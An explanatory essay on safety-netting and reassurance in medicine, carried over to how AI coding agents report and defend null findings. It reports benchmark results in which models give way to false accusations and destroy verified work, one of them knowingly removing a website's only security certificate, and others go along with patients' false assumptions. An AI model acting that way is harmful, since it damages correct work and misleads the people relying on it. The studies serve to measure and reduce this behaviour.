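Evidence that safety-netting makes patients safer is thin. Friedemann Smith and colleagues based their 15 recommendations on 95 documents, but only two of the 64 research articles among them were randomised trials. *Effectiveness of safety-netting approaches for acutely ill children* (Burvenich, Bos and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 30 studies. Giving parents advice on paper reduced the odds of a return visit by about a quarter and the odds of an antibiotic prescription by about a third, though the evidence on prescriptions had very low certainty. Neither result shows whether the children who needed to come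 back did so. Fewer visits could mean that parents coped well with harmless infections or that some waited too long with serious ones.

The case for safety-netting is partly what happens without it. Renzi, Whitaker and Wardle (2015), in *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a ‘false alarm’*, reviewed 19 studies of people whose doctors had investigated possible cancer symptoms and told them they did not have cancer. One man with bowel cancer recalled that after a clear examination of his colon he "did nothing for about two years", although he was still bleeding. In a study of 242 patients with bowel cancer, diagnosis took 10.2 months for those first given a different diagnosis and 2.4 months for the others. Part of that gap must exist because some cancers are harder to recognise, which makes both a wrong first diagnosis and a long delay more likely.

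The 19 studies show how an all-clear causes delay, but not how often, because most were small and relied on cancer patients' memories. Some patients assumed the all-clear also covered later symptoms, and others felt the doctor had dismissed them. A later interview study, *Unintended consequences of an ‘all-clear’ diagnosis for potential cancer symptoms*, found that a lack of advice about recurring symptoms also kept people from going back.

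### Whether negative tests reassure patients

Doctors often order a test they expect to be negative, hoping the result will reassure the patient. Rolfe and Burton (2013), in *Reassurance after diagnostic testing with a low pretest probability of serious disease*, combined 14 randomised trials of this practice, with 3,828 patients in total. Each trial compared patients who had a test with similar patients who did not.

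| Outcome | Trials that measured it | Effect of testing (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about illness | 3 | Odds ratio 0.87 (0.55 to 1.39) |
| General anxiety | 2 | Standardised difference 0.06 (−0.16 to 0.28) |
| Symptoms that persist | 10 | Odds ratio 0.99 (0.85 to 1.15) |
| Later visits to primary care | 11 | Odds ratio 0.77 (0.62 to 0.96), without outlying trials |

An odds ratio of 1 or a standardised difference of 0 means testing made no difference. Rolfe and Burton conclude that the tests do little to reassure patients. The evidence is strongest for symptoms, where the interval is fairly narrow. For worry about illness, the interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds to a 39% increase, so that result would be better described as "undetermined" than as "no effect".

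Testing seemed to reduce later visits, but doctors would have to test between 16 and 26 patients to prevent one visit, depending on the symptom. The physician Kurt Kroenke estimated that this would cost $4,000 to $16,000, according to the Los Angeles Times article *In many patients, diagnostic testing isn’t reassuring after all* (2013). Eight of the review's 14 trials were about indigestion. The review covered only patients with roughly a 0.5 to 3% chance of serious disease, and none in emergency departments, according to TheNNT's *Diagnostic Testing in Low Pretest Probability Patients for Patient Reassurance*.

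Petrie and Sherriff (2013), in *Normal diagnostic test results do not reassure patients*, suggest that a normal result can fail to help because a patient who doesn't know what the test was for may conclude that the doctor hasn't found the problem yet. They recommend explaining beforehand what a normal result would mean. Petrie had tested this on 92 people with chest pain, in a trial summarised in *Encounters between medical specialists and patients with medically unexplained physical symptoms*. Patients who received a pamphlet and a short discussion before an exercise test were less likely to still report pain a month later. A later pilot trial, *An intervention to reassure patients about test results*, gave every patient a pamphlet and found that an added talk with a nurse made no significant difference. The timing of the explanation may therefore matter more than repeating it, though neither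 trial establishes that.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the accounts of patients who were too reassured by an all-clear, because an average close to zero can include both people who worry as much as before and people who stop paying attention. Neither group knows what their test result covers or what would change it.

A software user can be like a patient who is still in pain. If their customers' programs keep crashing, hearing that one function is sound doesn't stop the crashes. Petrie and Sherriff say that offering a less serious explanation for the symptoms works better than saying only that nothing is seriously wrong. An agent can do this when it has evidence, such as a customer's log showing a release from before the fix. Without evidence, it should say that it doesn't know the cause, because a model asked for an explanation may invent one.

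### Saying when to look again

Neighbour's questions need little change to work for a coding agent. If the agent is right, customers on the current release will stop reporting the crash. If it is wrong, the crash will appear in that release's logs, and somebody should then reopen the report and run the function on the logged input.

A good sign that a null finding is wrong is one that the recipient would notice and that would rarely appear if the finding were correct. "Let me know if you have any problems" fails because customers have problems for many reasons. "The crash appears in the current release" is much better, if somebody reads the logs.

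The rule of three can help set the date. Suppose a surviving crash would affect one run in 1,000 and customers run the function 200 times a day. It would then have about a 95% chance of appearing within 3,000 runs, or 15 days. If the logs are still clean by then, the chance that the crash remains falls from 2.1% to about 0.1%. For a fault that would affect one run in a million, the same calculation gives 41 years, so waiting would not help.

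Some faults appear only when something changes, so an event is a better trigger than a date for checking again. The agent in the example should ask for another check when the team first lets two processes share a list, because the agent had not tested that case.

The agent can make sure the plan continues after its own work ends by adding its two tests to the set that runs before every release and recording the condition in the bug report, where the next reader will find it. Someone also has to be responsible for the follow-up. *Governing the attention dividend*, an article on health policy, recommends assigning it to a named clinician or team member, and argues that follow-up distinguishes reassurance from false reassurance.

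### When the user insists

A clear report may not satisfy the person who asked for it. CAVE-Bench, a benchmark by Mao and colleagues, tests what agents do when somebody wrongly blames their finished work. It has 365 tasks in six areas. In every scored run, the work is verifiably correct before the accusation. The files contain the reasons for the work, but the fact that would disprove the accusation is somewhere the agent can't look, such as a supplier's private dashboard. The right response is to keep the work and ask for the missing evidence.

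In one task, a manager blames a website's approved security certificate for a mismatch and asks the agent to sort it out. There is no replacement, so removing the certificate would cut off secure access to the site. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged this and removed the certificate anyway. The researchers replayed 60 secure connections to measure the damage, and all of them fail without the certificate.

Of the 14 models, Claude Sonnet 5 damaged correct work least often, in 12.5% of runs, and MiniMax-M2.7 most often, in 60.1%. Claude Opus 5 did so in 19.7% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2%. The weaker models usually accepted the blame and then acted on it. Stronger models did damage less often, but when they did, they had frequently already cited the evidence that the work was right, as Opus had in 59% of its damaging runs.

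Agents resisted the accusation on the basis of evidence about seven percentage points less often when they had completed and verified the work in the same session than when they had inherited it with saved records. The source of the accusation also mattered. When the accusation appeared in the project's own instructions or notes, agents accepted it and made the harmful change in 39.7% of runs.

Mao and colleagues then tried three remedies on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3. One was a written rule that the agent must present new evidence that someone could independently check in the project files before undoing verified work. The other two were software gates that block a destructive action until the agent cites such evidence or the user confirms the request again.

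| Remedy | Agent accepted the blame | Agent damaged the work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| Written evidence rule | 17.3% | 13.2% |
| Gate on every destructive action | 23.1% | 11.9% |
| Gate only when the agent seems to be giving in | 18.5% | 10.8% |

The written rule did the most to stop agents from accepting the blame, and the gates did slightly more to prevent damage. But every accusation in the benchmark was false, so an agent that ignored all complaints would have a perfect score.

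### Correcting the question

Users can also apply pressure without meaning to, by asking a question that assumes a fault. In *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) collected 1,103 questions from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer patients. In each, the clinician had corrected a false or unsafe assumption instead of answering the question as asked. In one of the paper's illustrations, a person finds a small bump under an arm and asks for the best treatments for lymphoma. A doctor would say that lymphoma is rare and that the bump is probably something milder, but a model may list chemotherapy options.

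The researchers gave 100 of the questions to five models. They counted how often each model corrected at least one false assumption, and how often it still gave the advice the clinician had withheld.

| Model | Corrected an assumption | Went along with it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 72% | 80% |
| MedGemma-27B | 71% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% |

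The two columns overlap. For GPT-5, at least 61 of the 100 answers must have done both. Doctors read ten answers in which GPT-5 had made a correction. In three of them, the correction took up 5% of the text or less, and detailed help with the original request "drowned out" the warning.

Telling the models which assumptions were false helped, but Opus still went along with 33% of them and GPT-5 with 60%. Recognising a false assumption and declining to go along with it therefore seem to be separate skills.

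GPT-5 graded the answers, and doctors agreed with 93% of the labels they checked. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The test also contains no questions with sound assumptions, so it can't measure how often a model would "correct" a patient who was right.

A code review can hide a null finding in the same way. If a user asks for the best fix for the crash, an agent might mention that the crash is gone and then offer three patches. The user will probably apply one. The agent should say there is nothing to fix, explain how it knows, and leave the patches out.

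### When the user is right

A reviewer that has learned to resist pressure may stand by a mistaken finding that nothing is wrong. One patient in the review by Renzi and colleagues had testicular cancer. A hospital doctor had examined him, told him nothing was wrong and scolded him for not accepting a junior colleague's opinion. The patient's return with the same symptoms was a reason to look again, but the doctor treated it as disobedience.

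Agents made a similar mistake on FixedBench when they left half-fixed programs unchanged despite an accurate bug report. Prompting agents to stand firm makes them reject valid hints too.

A true complaint can help even when it gives no details. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding agents submitted faulty work without noticing, and the researchers told them only that verification had failed. Sending this message after every failed submission raised the share of work completed by 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model, but it also raised the rate at which agents broke things that had worked by 3 to 9 points, because they didn't know what to repair. For two of the models, repeating the message over eight rounds raised the share of faulty submissions repaired from 30% to between 54 and 59%, with little gain after the fourth round. The researchers conclude that telling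 an agent what is wrong works better than giving it more attempts.

### Telling insistence from evidence

A message is evidence of a fault to the extent that it is more likely to arrive if the fault exists than if it doesn't. Take the agent that puts the chance that the crash survives at 2.1%. Some customers have an old release or a different bug, so they may write "it's still broken" even if the crash is gone. Suppose that message is three times as likely if the crash survives as if it doesn't. The chance then rises to 6%, above the action threshold of 4.8%, so the agent changes its null finding to "undetermined" until it has looked again.

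If the same customer repeats the message more angrily, the chance that the crash survives barely changes, because a customer who believes the claim will repeat it whether or not it is true. A log showing the crash in the current release might be 100 times as likely if the crash survives as if it doesn't, which would raise the chance from the original 2.1% to 68%.

This suggests that the reviewer should reopen the question when a message adds something the reviewer hasn't considered, but change the work only when a check finds a fault. If the reviewer can't run the check, it should leave the work as it is and ask for whatever is missing.

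| Message | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| "It's still broken," for the first time | Rerun the tests, and ask for the input and the release number |
| The same claim again, now urgent and from a director | Keep the conclusion and repeat the request for details |
| A log of the crash in the current release | Run that input on that release, and repair the function if it fails |
| "It fails on a partner's server," which the agent can't reach | Answer "undetermined", change nothing, and name the record that would settle it |

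A director may have the authority to order a change even when nothing is wrong. The agent can carry out that decision after warning of the consequences, but it shouldn't rewrite its report to say it found a fault.

Mao and colleagues came closest to testing this rule when they tested their written evidence rule. Their test covers only half of the problem because it did not include true accusations, though they point out that their design could include them. A full test would give agents both correct and faulty work, follow each with an accusation backed by either bare insistence or a checkable detail, and count both the good work they damage and the faults they refuse to reconsider.
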